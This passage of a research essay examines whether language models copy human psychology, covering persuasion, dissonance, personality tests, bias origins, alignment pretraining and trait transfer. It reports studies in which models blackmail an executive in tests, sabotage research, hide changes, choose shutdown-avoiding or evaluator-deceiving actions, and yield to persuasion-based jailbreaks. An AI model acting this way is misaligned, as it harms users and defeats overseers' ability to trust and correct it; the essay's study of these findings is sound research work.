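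The rise was 16 points, compared with nearly 40 in 2025. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant. That may be true, but the newer study also used harder requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They also warn against treating the table as a ranking, because the effect of a principle depended heavily on how they turned it into a prompt.

The conversations involved only models, so there is no figure for people facing the same requests, and only the direction of the effects can be compared with human behavior. The largest effect, from commitment, also has an explanation specific to systems that continue text. The researchers first got the model to grant an easier, related request. People are usually thought to grant the larger request that follows because they want to be consistent with what they have already done. A model can do the same without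 wanting anything, because text tends to be consistent, and once it shows an assistant answering one such question, the most likely continuation is that the assistant answers the next.

The other principles are harder to explain this way. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing that people defer to experts and are lenient with their own group, and that training on human ratings then rewards politeness and cooperation, which makes the models even easier to persuade. They present this as the most plausible explanation but say they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

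### Changing one's mind after writing an essay

People who oppose a policy but agree to write an essay in its favour often like the policy better afterwards. According to the classic theory of cognitive dissonance, arguing against their own opinion makes them uncomfortable, and they shift the opinion to relieve the discomfort. The theory also predicts a larger shift when people feel they chose to write the essay, because otherwise they can explain it as something they were told to do.

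In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about a statistical topic as a control. They then told it to ignore the essay and give its true view of Putin on four seven-point scales. The larger of their two studies had 900 runs. In half, they ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them.

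GPT-4o's ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay. Psychologists usually measure such a difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, and conventionally call 0.8 large. The d between runs with favourable and unfavourable essays was 3.23 when the model was ordered to write the essay and 4.18 when it was nominally given a choice. Choice widened the gap between the two averages by about a third. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the essays and found that differences in quality didn't account for the effect of choice. They concluded that GPT-4o had developed an "analog form of humanlike cognitive selfhood".

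They note that values this high don't occur in research on people, but this comparison overstates the model's effect. People come to such an experiment with different opinions about Putin, which increases the spread of their ratings and lowers d. Nine hundred runs of GPT-4o all sample a single system and differ much less, so a modest shift in the ratings can produce a huge d.

In a letter to the journal, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) argued that Lehr and colleagues hadn't ruled out an obvious alternative explanation, that a favourable essay in the context window (the text available to the model when it answers) might make favourable ratings more likely. Lehr and colleagues had argued that such an effect shouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice. The critics replied that everything a model does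 is a function of its context window, including its response to the words "freely choose", and that trivial changes to a prompt can drastically alter the output. In the letter's preprint, they also reported that GPT-4o's ratings followed the slant of an essay no matter who had written it. If so, the shift in ratings isn't specific to a conflict between the model's own act and its opinion.

Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and had never suggested it was sentient. They also said that new data invalidated the critics' evidence. Even if the critics are right about authorship, it explains the overall shift better than it explains the extra effect of choice.

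The mixture of writers described in the previous section can explain the effect of choice without assuming that the model has a self. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all writers admire Putin. If admirers and critics alike praise him when ordered to, the essay is no evidence of its writer's opinion, and the chance that the writer is an admirer stays at 50 per cent. If they are free to choose, and 80 per cent of admirers but only 20 per cent of critics praise him, the chance that someone who praised him is an admirer rises to 80 per cent. A model that predicts how the essay's writer would rate Putin should therefore give higher ratings after a free choice, and the calculation involves no discomfort. Self-perception theory, one theory of the human effect, similarly holds that people work out their own attitudes by observing what they do. An experimenter could test the explanation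 by telling GPT-4o that a stranger wrote the essay, by choice or under orders, and asking it to predict the stranger's rating.

The human evidence is also weaker than it looks. In 2024, researchers in 39 laboratories published a repeat of the essay experiment with 4,898 people. Writing against one's opinion shifted attitudes compared with writing a neutral essay, but there was no significant difference between people given high and low choice. Another analysis found a shift only among those who *felt* that they had chosen freely, so the theory may still be right. But the largest human test did not find the effect of instructed choice that textbooks describe and GPT-4o showed.

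### Answering personality questionnaires

Personality psychologists usually describe people by five broad traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They measure these "Big Five" by asking people how well various statements describe them. In people, the scores are fairly stable, correlate with one another in known ways, and predict behaviour to some extent; extraverts, for instance, take more risks. Language models can also answer these questionnaires, and under some conditions their profiles resemble human norms.

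Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether models' questionnaire answers correlate with their behaviour. They first gave six small open models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. To measure how consistent the answers were, they asked each version every question 27 times, with three repetitions for each combination of three general prompts and three randomness settings.

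The instruction-tuned models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did, and their answers varied less on five of the six traits. In the instruction-tuned models, high self-regulation went with conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness, extraversion and low neuroticism, mostly as it does in people. In the base models, it was reliably linked only to conscientiousness and agreeableness. Judging by the questionnaires alone, instruction tuning seems to have given these models a personality.

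The researchers then took twelve instruction-tuned models, from a small Qwen 2.5 up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave them tasks adapted from experiments on people:

- To measure risk-taking, they had the model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- To measure stereotyping, they had it pair the names of two social groups with pleasant and unpleasant words.
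- To measure honesty, they asked factual questions, some about things that don't exist, and compared the model's confidence with its accuracy. They also asked for its confidence a second time, to see whether it stayed the same.
- To measure sycophancy, they posed a moral dilemma, then posed it again with a user's opposing opinion attached, and recorded whether the model switched sides.

Han and colleagues used earlier research on people to predict how each trait should relate to behaviour on each task. For example, more agreeable people should give way to others more. For each model, Han and colleagues estimated how its trait scores related to its behaviour and checked whether the direction matched the human one. Only about 24 per cent of the links were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the human direction, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

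At the usual threshold, about 5 per cent of links would be significant by chance alone, so 24 per cent may mean that the self-reports are related to behaviour, though not in the way they are in people. The larger models did somewhat better. The direction of the link matched the one found in people in 64 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, compared with 43 to 50 per cent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the large Qwen3 was clearly above chance, and with twelve models tested, the probability that at least one would score that high by chance was roughly one in four.

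Psychologists find the link between extraversion and risk-taking by comparing different people, but Han and colleagues compared answers from the same model under different prompts and random settings. A model with a stable personality would give nearly the same answers every time, leaving little variation in which to find a link. We would therefore expect near-chance results from such a model even if its self-description were accurate.

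Their last experiment largely gets around this, because it creates the variation. They told the models to be agreeable, using three different styles of prompt, and measured how well the scores predicted whether a model had received the instruction. Each standard deviation increase in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by roughly 40 to 80. The same increase in sycophancy barely changed the odds for two of the prompt styles and raised them by at most about 40 per cent for the third. An instruction to be self-regulated could likewise be detected from the questionnaire but not from the card game. That instruction also raised conscientiousness more than self-regulation, and made the models describe themselves as less open and less agreeable.

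Telling these models who they were changed what they wrote about themselves far more than what they did. They reproduced what people say about themselves without reproducing how such people behave. The experiment covers only two traits, with one task for each, and none of the models reasons before answering. Still, it is direct evidence that in 2025 a questionnaire was a poor guide to a model's behaviour.

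### Models that have read the experiments

Any of these tests may be contaminated, meaning that the model was trained on the study used to test it. Psychologists publish their materials and results, and both end up in training data. A model could then give the typical human answer because it learned that answer from psychology papers, rather than because it copied the psychology of ordinary writers. Contamination can also make a model look less human than it is, if the model has memorized the correct answer to a trick question.

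Changing the numbers in a well-known puzzle is an easy precaution against memorised answers. If a scarf and a hat cost $63 together and the scarf costs $40 more than the hat, the hat costs $11.50, and the tempting answer is $23. A model that has only memorised "ten cents", the tempting answer to the original bat-and-ball puzzle, can't produce either answer. But it may still recognise the type of puzzle and know how people go wrong on it, so entirely new problems are better. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems for this reason, then gave them to people too so they didn't have to assume that the human effect would carry over.

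The most convincing control is to test for an effect that people don't know they have, since they can't describe it in writing. The link between the models' confidence and people's response times is close to such an effect. Nobody wrote down which of these arguments would take people a few seconds longer, and the arguments didn't exist when the models were trained. Belief bias is therefore the only one of the five findings that clearly passes both kinds of control.

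The persuasion effect passes the weaker test, because the requests and prompts were new and the controls rule out length and tone as the cause. But Cialdini's principles are among the best-known ideas in psychology, so a model could have learned them from marketing textbooks as well as from people's behaviour, though it would be odd for a model to become susceptible to persuasion techniques by reading descriptions of them.

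Acerbi and Stubbersfield reused the original stories, so ChatGPT could have been repeating published findings from its training data. It isn't clear how much this matters. A request to shorten a story gives a model little reason to recall what a journal article found about it, and ChatGPT missed the early preference for details that break stereotypes, which a model repeating the original study might have reproduced. Running the test with new stories would settle whether recall affected the results.

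The essay experiment used a new topic, but Lehr and colleagues took the instruction about free choice from the standard procedure, which decades of papers and textbooks describe along with the expected result. GPT-4o's results match those descriptions better than they match the results from the 4,898 people, so there is a serious possibility of contamination, meaning that GPT-4o learned the expected result from its training text. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o inferred that someone who writes an essay willingly probably agrees with it.

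The questionnaires' questions are public, and a model could answer them coherently just by knowing what the words mean. For example, someone who claims to be disciplined should also claim to finish what they start. The human-looking profiles are therefore weak evidence of anything. This objection applies much less to the gap between self-report and behaviour. Han and colleagues point out that exposure to the tests did not give the models a coherent link between the two, and that the link should have looked more human if the models had learned from the published studies how agreeable or self-controlled people behave.

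## Tracing a tendency to the data that produced it

A language model that judges arguments by their conclusions, as people do, may not have learned the habit from people. Similar traits can develop separately, as human and octopus eyes did.

There are at least four possible explanations for a human-like tendency in a model. The model may have copied the tendency from text in which people display it. It may have copied the tendency from text about AI, such as a novel about a computer that refuses to be switched off. It may have developed the tendency independently because doing so helped it score well in training, which is one of the two explanations Lampinen and colleagues offered for belief bias. Or post-training may have added the tendency. For example, if raters like flattery, reinforcement learning can teach the model to flatter regardless of what was in the pretraining text.

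All four explanations predict that the model will resemble people, so a closer comparison with people won't distinguish between the explanations. An experimenter has to change one part of training, keep everything else the same and see whether the tendency changes.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from people's text | How people behave in the pretraining text | The tendency changes with them |
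| Copied from text about AI | How AI systems behave in the pretraining text | The tendency changes with them, mainly when the model is acting as an AI |
| Reached independently | Remove the tendency from the text, but keep the conditions that make it useful | The tendency comes back |
| Added by post-training | The post-training data, on the same base model | The tendency follows the new data |

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it with different data fairly easily. Changing how people behave in the pretraining text is much harder, because human habits run through nearly all of it. Researchers could test whether a network can develop belief bias independently by training it on an artificial corpus, like Andreas's encyclopedia, written by imaginary authors who reason perfectly but mostly about things that are true. If the network still accepted invalid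 arguments with believable conclusions, it could not have copied the bias from those authors. Several explanations can also hold at once, since post-training may strengthen a tendency that pretraining supplied.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether cognitive biases come from pretraining or from instruction tuning. They measured each bias by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen, one version asks what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose. The other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It is positive when the model shows the bias found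 in people and negative when it shows the reverse. They scored 32 biases, 30 of them from an existing benchmark with 1,000 test cases for each.

Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because their developers had published the training data and the models' biases differed enough for the effect of swapping instruction data to show up. On one measure of belief bias, the developers' instruction tuning had moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. If the instruction data caused this difference, training OLMo on T5's instructions should make its score positive.

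Before swapping anything, they had to find out how much of a bias is due to chance. They finetuned each model on its own instruction data three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a standard knowledge test. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another, so a single finetuned model doesn't reliably show which biases its training data will produce.

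Averaging over the three seeds improved the correlation with the scores of the developers' original models, to 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues call these correlations strong, but they correspond to only about 24 and 35 per cent of the variance. Chance may not be the only reason the retrained models differed from the originals. To save computing time, the researchers trained a limited set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and cut T5's instruction data from 15 million examples to 350,000.

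They then trained each pretrained model on the other's instruction data, again with three seeds. Together with the first round, this gave twelve models, covering every combination of pretrained model and instruction data. They treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked whether the points grouped better by pretrained model or by instruction data. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is

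s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a model's average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means no real grouping.

Grouping the models by pretraining gave a score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that searched for the two most natural groups, given no labels for the models, also scored 0.104. When it used separate scores for each scenario, its groups matched the two pretrained models with two exceptions. Whichever instructions the models were trained on, scores for belief bias and the certainty effect (an excessive preference for sure outcomes) remained negative for most models based on OLMo and positive for most based on T5.

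Pretraining clearly matters more than instruction data in this experiment, but even 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same pretraining were about 11 per cent closer to each other than models with different pretraining, with average distances of 1.183 and 1.327. Shared instruction data made models about 4 per cent closer. Two models with the same pretraining could still have quite different biases.

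T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture and size, so the result might reflect the networks as much as the text they learned from. Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on Llama 2 and Mistral, which both have about 7 billion parameters, using versions that other people had finetuned. The models again grouped by pretraining.

The pretrained models showed almost none of these biases. On the three measures for which the paper gives figures, OLMo scored between 0.00 and 0.04, and T5 between −0.03 and 0.09. Itzhak and colleagues therefore propose that pretraining creates a "latent bias" and finetuning brings it out. A simpler possibility is that these base models answered questions too poorly for any bias to show. That would also fit the belief bias that Lampinen and colleagues found in other base models.

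So instruction tuning is probably not the main source of these biases, although the experiment didn't include reinforcement learning. The swap also can't show whether a bias came from human text, from text about AI or from the model solving the same problem independently, because all three would be part of pretraining. Text about AI is an unlikely source of a bias such as anchoring, but a much more plausible source of self-interest and deceit.

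### Self-interest from evolved writers

A model that copied people's self-interest might work against its users, whereas copying their belief bias would sometimes make it reason badly. In *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*, Dearnaley argues from evolution that human text teaches models self-interest. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, so human drives serve the interests of a person and their relatives. People cooperate very well, but as allies who each benefit, and the alliance ends when one of them stops benefiting.

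He gives the example of employers and employees, who act as if they had each other's interests at heart until one resigns or the other announces layoffs. He thinks a grandmother's love is the closest people come to caring about someone else's welfare for its own sake, since she can't have more children to save her resources for. People with such drives wrote the training text, and a base model learns from it to portray power-seeking, deceit, laziness and greed. He doesn't list self-preservation, but the same reasoning applies, since ancestors who didn't mind dying would have left fewer descendants.

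In comments on LessWrong, Dearnaley (posting as RogerDearnaley) describes humans as "semi-aligned". Some are criminals, but most are fairly decent, particularly when laws and incentives encourage it, and small groups have rarely seized all the power in a society. He argues that models copied from humans should be semi-aligned too, rather than wholly selfish, and that their failures should mostly be ordinary human ones, such as telling people what they want to hear. He wrote this at another user's request, as the case for a particular position, and said that his own beliefs were more nuanced.

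Evolution also produced some of people's better behaviour. Dearnaley points out that most people in experiments go out of their way to punish someone who has broken a moral norm, even when neither they nor their families were harmed. Similar experiments haven't found this in other primates, so he infers that it evolved after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, some seven million years ago. If language models learn greed from human text, they should learn this sense of justice from it too.

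A theory that predicts both selfishness and decency is hard to refute, because a model that blackmails someone and a model that refuses to would both be behaving like people. To test the theory, researchers would need to know how often people do each in a given situation and compare the model's rate with theirs.

The theory also has to explain whose interests a model would serve. Human writing contains many people protecting their own jobs and lives, and a model can predict what they will do. When its prompt describes it as an AI system about to be replaced, it has to predict what an AI would do, and a lot of writing is directly about that.

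### Changing what the text says about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects how models behave. They compared 6.9-billion-parameter language models trained on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. Each model went through ordinary pretraining on about 500 billion tokens, then midtraining on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text.

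The baseline model was trained on unfiltered text. For a second model, the researchers filtered out documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as evil, which removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining documents. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, written by other language models, that made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems misbehaving when the stakes were high, while the other's described AI systems behaving well in the same situations, often after considering misbehaving.

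Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The researchers had generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these scenarios, which were based on articles and similar sources. They set aside the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect would extend to situations the documents hadn't covered.

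The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that went against their developers' or users' wishes. It includes two more models that received synthetic documents only in an extra billion tokens of training just before post-training, and half of those tokens were synthetic. All the models had the same post-training, which consisted of 2.15 million example conversations followed by training on pairs of better and worse replies.

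| Text about AI | Base model, articles | Base model, textbooks | After post-training, articles | After post-training, textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 39.0% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
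| Good behaviour added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 12.6% |

Text about AI can have a large effect on these choices. Adding examples of good behaviour cut misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent, and by about as much on the textbook scenarios. Most of the difference remained after post-training, when the model with good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 13 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for the baseline.

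The results for bad examples are less consistent. Adding them throughout pretraining barely changed the base model, but after post-training that model behaved better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, but don't have a firm explanation. When the bad examples came at the end, the model behaved worse than the baseline both before and after post-training.

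The comparison between the filtered model and the baseline matters most for the origin of self-interest, because only these two differ in the text about AI that people actually write. On the article scenarios, filtering reduced misaligned answers from 45 to 31 per cent in the base models, but only from 35 to 31 per cent after post-training. Even the larger reduction may be partly an artefact. Each scenario appears with its options in both orders, so a model that picks an answer by its position will score 50 per cent. The baseline had the strongest preference for one position, which would have pulled its score towards 50 per cent whatever it had learned about AI.

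The filtered model still chose the misaligned action in nearly a third of the article scenarios. With so little text about AI to learn from, it may have drawn on how people behave, or it may often have guessed. Tice and colleagues raise the possibility of guessing when they discuss its scores on a separate personality test, which were close to chance.

The experiment also bears on whether models reach self-interest independently. Tice and colleagues designed the misaligned options to be useful for almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Base models trained on different text about AI chose these options at rates ranging from under 1 per cent to over 73 per cent on identical questions. The text should have made little difference if the models had chosen the options by working out how useful they were. However, these were small models picking a letter without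 reasoning first. A more capable system trained by reinforcement learning to finish long tasks might still discover that being shut down would keep it from finishing them.

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary by chance. The good examples also closely resembled the test. Fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind and steadfast AI companion, improved the models' choices much less. Tice and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too small to apply gentle stories to high-stakes decisions, or that too much of the text may have been plot and scenery.

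### Why Claude blackmailed people in tests

Larger models do seem to learn from fiction, according to Anthropic's investigation of its own models. *Teaching Claude why* reports that earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs (the figure for Claude Opus 4) in the test where an email assistant discovers an executive's affair. It also reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test.

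*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, considers three explanations. Post-training meant to make the model well behaved might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Another part of post-training, such as skills training, might have had a bad side effect. Or post-training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

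Kutasov and colleagues now think the last explanation is largely right. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training for good behaviour used ordinary conversations, without the tools for sending emails or running programs that the model has in these tests. They think the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go, and that it most likely learned from science fiction how an AI is expected to act.

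One piece of evidence comes from running a reduced version of post-training on a smaller model, whose misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If post-training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. The result is weaker evidence against blackmail being a side effect of post-training, because the reduced version concentrated on training for good behaviour and so left out much of what might have caused a side effect.

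The researchers also varied the AI's name in a related test, which gives the model an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Post-training had presumably taught the model to associate good behaviour with the character named Claude, so without that name it was more likely to portray a different AI. But the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

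Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to behave. The stories reduced misbehaviour in the tests even though they weren't about blackmail. With a larger set that also included documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

This shows that stories about AI can change the behaviour, but not that other stories caused it. In another experiment, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Anthropic's best training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests had cut misbehaviour from 22 to about 1 per cent, using about 85 million tokens. The advice conversations worked as well with only 3 million. The users faced the dilemmas, not the model,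 so the improvement didn't depend on stories about how an AI behaves. If advice about human dilemmas can reduce blackmail, the success of friendly robot stories is weak evidence about where the blackmail came from.

Fiction about people could also have supplied the blackmail plot by itself. A thriller in which an employee learns that he is about to be fired and that his boss is having an affair will probably include a threat. One could test this by giving the model the same emails but making the character a human assistant. If the model wrote blackmail just as often, science fiction would not be needed to explain it. If it wrote blackmail much less often, that would favour Anthropic's account.

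Related behaviour may persist even though blackmail has stopped in this test. In a follow-up published by Anthropic, AI agents in simulated workplaces altered records or hid a change to a program.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

Google's Gemini models blackmail people in a version of the same test, but apparently for a different reason. Companies often use an existing model to write the example replies for a new model's post-training. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update, investigates how this practice affects three traits: blackmail, a tendency to express distress when the model is repeatedly told it is wrong, and a refusal to believe that the year is 2026.

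In one experiment, the base version of Gemini 3 Flash was trained on different sets of replies to the same 10,000 prompts. The prompts came from the training data of OLMo 3, an open model that doesn't blackmail or doubt the date. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the replies, the trained model still did both. Both traits largely disappeared with the replies originally used to train OLMo, which came from two other models. The same happened with replies from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, so the effect wasn't specific to OLMo's data.

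Since only the replies differed, they must have caused most of the two traits. Distress, however, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to OLMo's, whichever model had written the replies.

Blackmail depended heavily on 540 prompts whose replies involved role-play. When the team used OLMo's replies for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest, the blackmail went away. Deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind interprets this as a sign that Gemini blackmails because it readily takes on roles. This is close to Anthropic's idea that Claude was continuing a story, except that Gemini's post-training examples seem to have encouraged the behavior.

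In a later replication, the traits still passed between open models from different companies. With Google's Gemma 4 31B as the teacher and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super as the student, the student's blackmail rate rose from about 5 to 26 per cent. Deleting the role-play prompts again made no difference, but replacing Gemma's replies to them with those of a model that rarely blackmails reduced the rate to 9 per cent. Gemma's replies produced almost no blackmail in a smaller base model from the Qwen family, so a trait doesn't pass to every student.

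The most surprising result in the replication was that a Llama model picked up censorship from a Qwen model's replies to ordinary questions. When asked about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tiananmen, the Qwen model denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts, while Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B denied about 1 per cent. After training on Qwen's replies to 20,000 general prompts, the Llama model denied about 35 per cent, even though the researcher had removed the only four exchanges that a classifier flagged as sensitive. Something in the remaining replies must have carried the habit, perhaps the way Qwen handles politics in general, but nobody has identified it.

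If a trait can pass through text that doesn't appear to display it, human traits might pass into models the same way, depending on how the transfer works.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is a form of transfer in which a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. According to Google DeepMind, it happens when the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it started from the same parameters. The text then doesn't need to contain any clue that a reader could recognise.

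A simplified calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let θ be the parameters that both models start from. Training the teacher to have some trait changes its parameters to θ + δ. For any input x, let J(x) be the matrix that describes how small changes in the parameters change the network's output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly J(x)δ. If we train the student to reduce the squared difference, the first small step changes its parameters by

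Δ = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) δ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the same direction as the teacher did, we take the dot product of the two changes:

δ · Δ = η |J(x) δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move that way at all. This is true whatever x is about. If δ is the change that gave the teacher its trait, then imitating the teacher on an unrelated subject can give the student some of the trait too. (The calculation covers one small step and assumes that the student sees the teacher's full output. With sampled words, it holds on average.)

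If the student had started from different parameters, the calculation would fail at the first step. Its parameters would have different functions from the teacher's, so the difference between their outputs would no longer be J(x)δ, and a change that produces greed in one network might have no recognisable effect in the other.

Subliminal learning can't copy human psychology into a model, because people and language models have no starting point in common. A brain has no list of parameters that corresponds to the network's, and nobody trains a model from a copy of a writer's brain. Anything a model learns about its writers therefore has to come from patterns in what they wrote. For example, a model can learn about greed from greedy people's shopping lists only if those lists differ from everyone else's.

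Those patterns may still be too subtle for a person or a classifier to notice. Filtering the text didn't stop the transfers from Gemma and Qwen, but subliminal learning is unlikely to explain them, because the teachers and students came from different families. Google DeepMind also considers it an unlikely explanation for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it says had different initialisations. Mild versions of a trait may get past the filter, or the student may infer from many small signs what sort of character would write such replies, as in the persona selection model.

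Removing a human tendency from pretraining text would probably be harder still. Deleting every openly selfish passage would leave everything else that selfish people wrote, from product reviews to advice on negotiating a salary. In the experiments with Gemini and Gemma, replacing the replies worked, but deleting them did not. A proper test of whether models inherit self-interest from people might therefore need a large body of text in which people face the same situations but behave less selfishly.

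## How model size limits the copy

A model can learn a habit from human writing only if its network has enough capacity, however common the habit is. Researchers usually approximate capacity, meaning how much a network can store and compute, by counting its parameters. Some have also measured storage directly by training networks on data whose information content they know exactly, then checking how much of it the networks retained.

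### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people. For each person, a program picked a gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists. It then wrote these details up in English, varying the sentences and their order. The list of birth cities had 200 entries, so specifying one takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. All six details together take 47.6 bits.

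A network that hasn't learned a detail finds it surprising, so the loss shows how much is missing. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the loss on names and details, since a phrase like "was born on" contains no knowledge about anybody. The number of bits stored per parameter is then

N × (log₂ N₀ + 47.6 − name loss − detail loss) / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), P the number of parameters, and both losses are in bits per person. Take ten million people. A network that knows them all perfectly has no loss on the details. It can't know whose biography comes next, though, so it still loses log₂ 10,000,000, or 23.3 bits, on each name. Since log₂ N₀ is 27.3, the network has stored 4 bits for each name and 47.6 for the details, or 516 million bits in all.

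The networks were versions of GPT-2 with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. The best stored at least 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts about the ten million people would take about 258 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But the networks reached 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

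In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much networks can store by using random strings instead of English. They trained networks with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each string carries 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits were still needed to encode the strings using the network's probabilities, and counted the reduction as stored. The networks memorised small sets of strings completely. With larger sets, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

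The figure depends on the set-up. The biography networks also had to learn English sentences, which may account for part of the difference. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small networks that memorised random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of unpublished models from the facts they can reproduce, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

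### Why facts are an imperfect guide to tendencies

These experiments used random data so that the network could not infer one fact from another. For example, it had to store each invented person's university separately. A human tendency, however, recurs across many people and passages. A network that has learned that annoyed guests judge hotel rooms harshly can use this to predict the text of thousands of reviews, so a tendency may take up far less room than a list of facts that improves prediction by the same amount.

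Copying a human tendency can require computation as well as storage. To recognise that a sarcastic compliment comes from an annoyed guest, a network has to combine several clues, and it may have plenty of storage but too few steps of calculation to combine them. Bits per parameter measures only storage, so it is an incomplete measure of capacity.

When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real web text, the networks memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. With more text, the networks kept less about each passage. Their predictions of unseen text got worse as the training set approached their capacity, then improved rapidly once the training set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full network has to share information between passages to save space, and so learns general patterns. With enough training text, the networks completed passages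 from the training set hardly more often than unseen ones.

Real models are trained on far more text than they can memorize. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about 0.002 bits per token. Limited size therefore makes the copy worse in some ways, but it also pushes the model to learn what human sentences have in common, including the habits of mind behind them, because it can't memorize the sentences themselves.

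### Storing kinds of people instead of people

The same limit applies to what a model can store about individual writers. Suppose that a model with 8 billion parameters stores 2 bits in each, or 16 billion bits in all. Suppose also, for illustration, that 100 million people wrote its training text and that it keeps 100 bits about each, roughly the information in two of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. This would take up 10 billion bits, leaving 6 billion for grammar, vocabulary, facts about the world and everything people have in common.

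Even this is generous, because most people's writing appears in training data far fewer than 1,000 times. At 1 bit per parameter, the rate Allen-Zhu and Li found after 100 exposures, the 10 billion bits about the writers wouldn't fit. A model with 405 billion parameters would have plenty of room, since those bits would take up about 1 per cent of its storage at the higher rate. But most writers would still appear too rarely in its training data for it to learn much about them individually.

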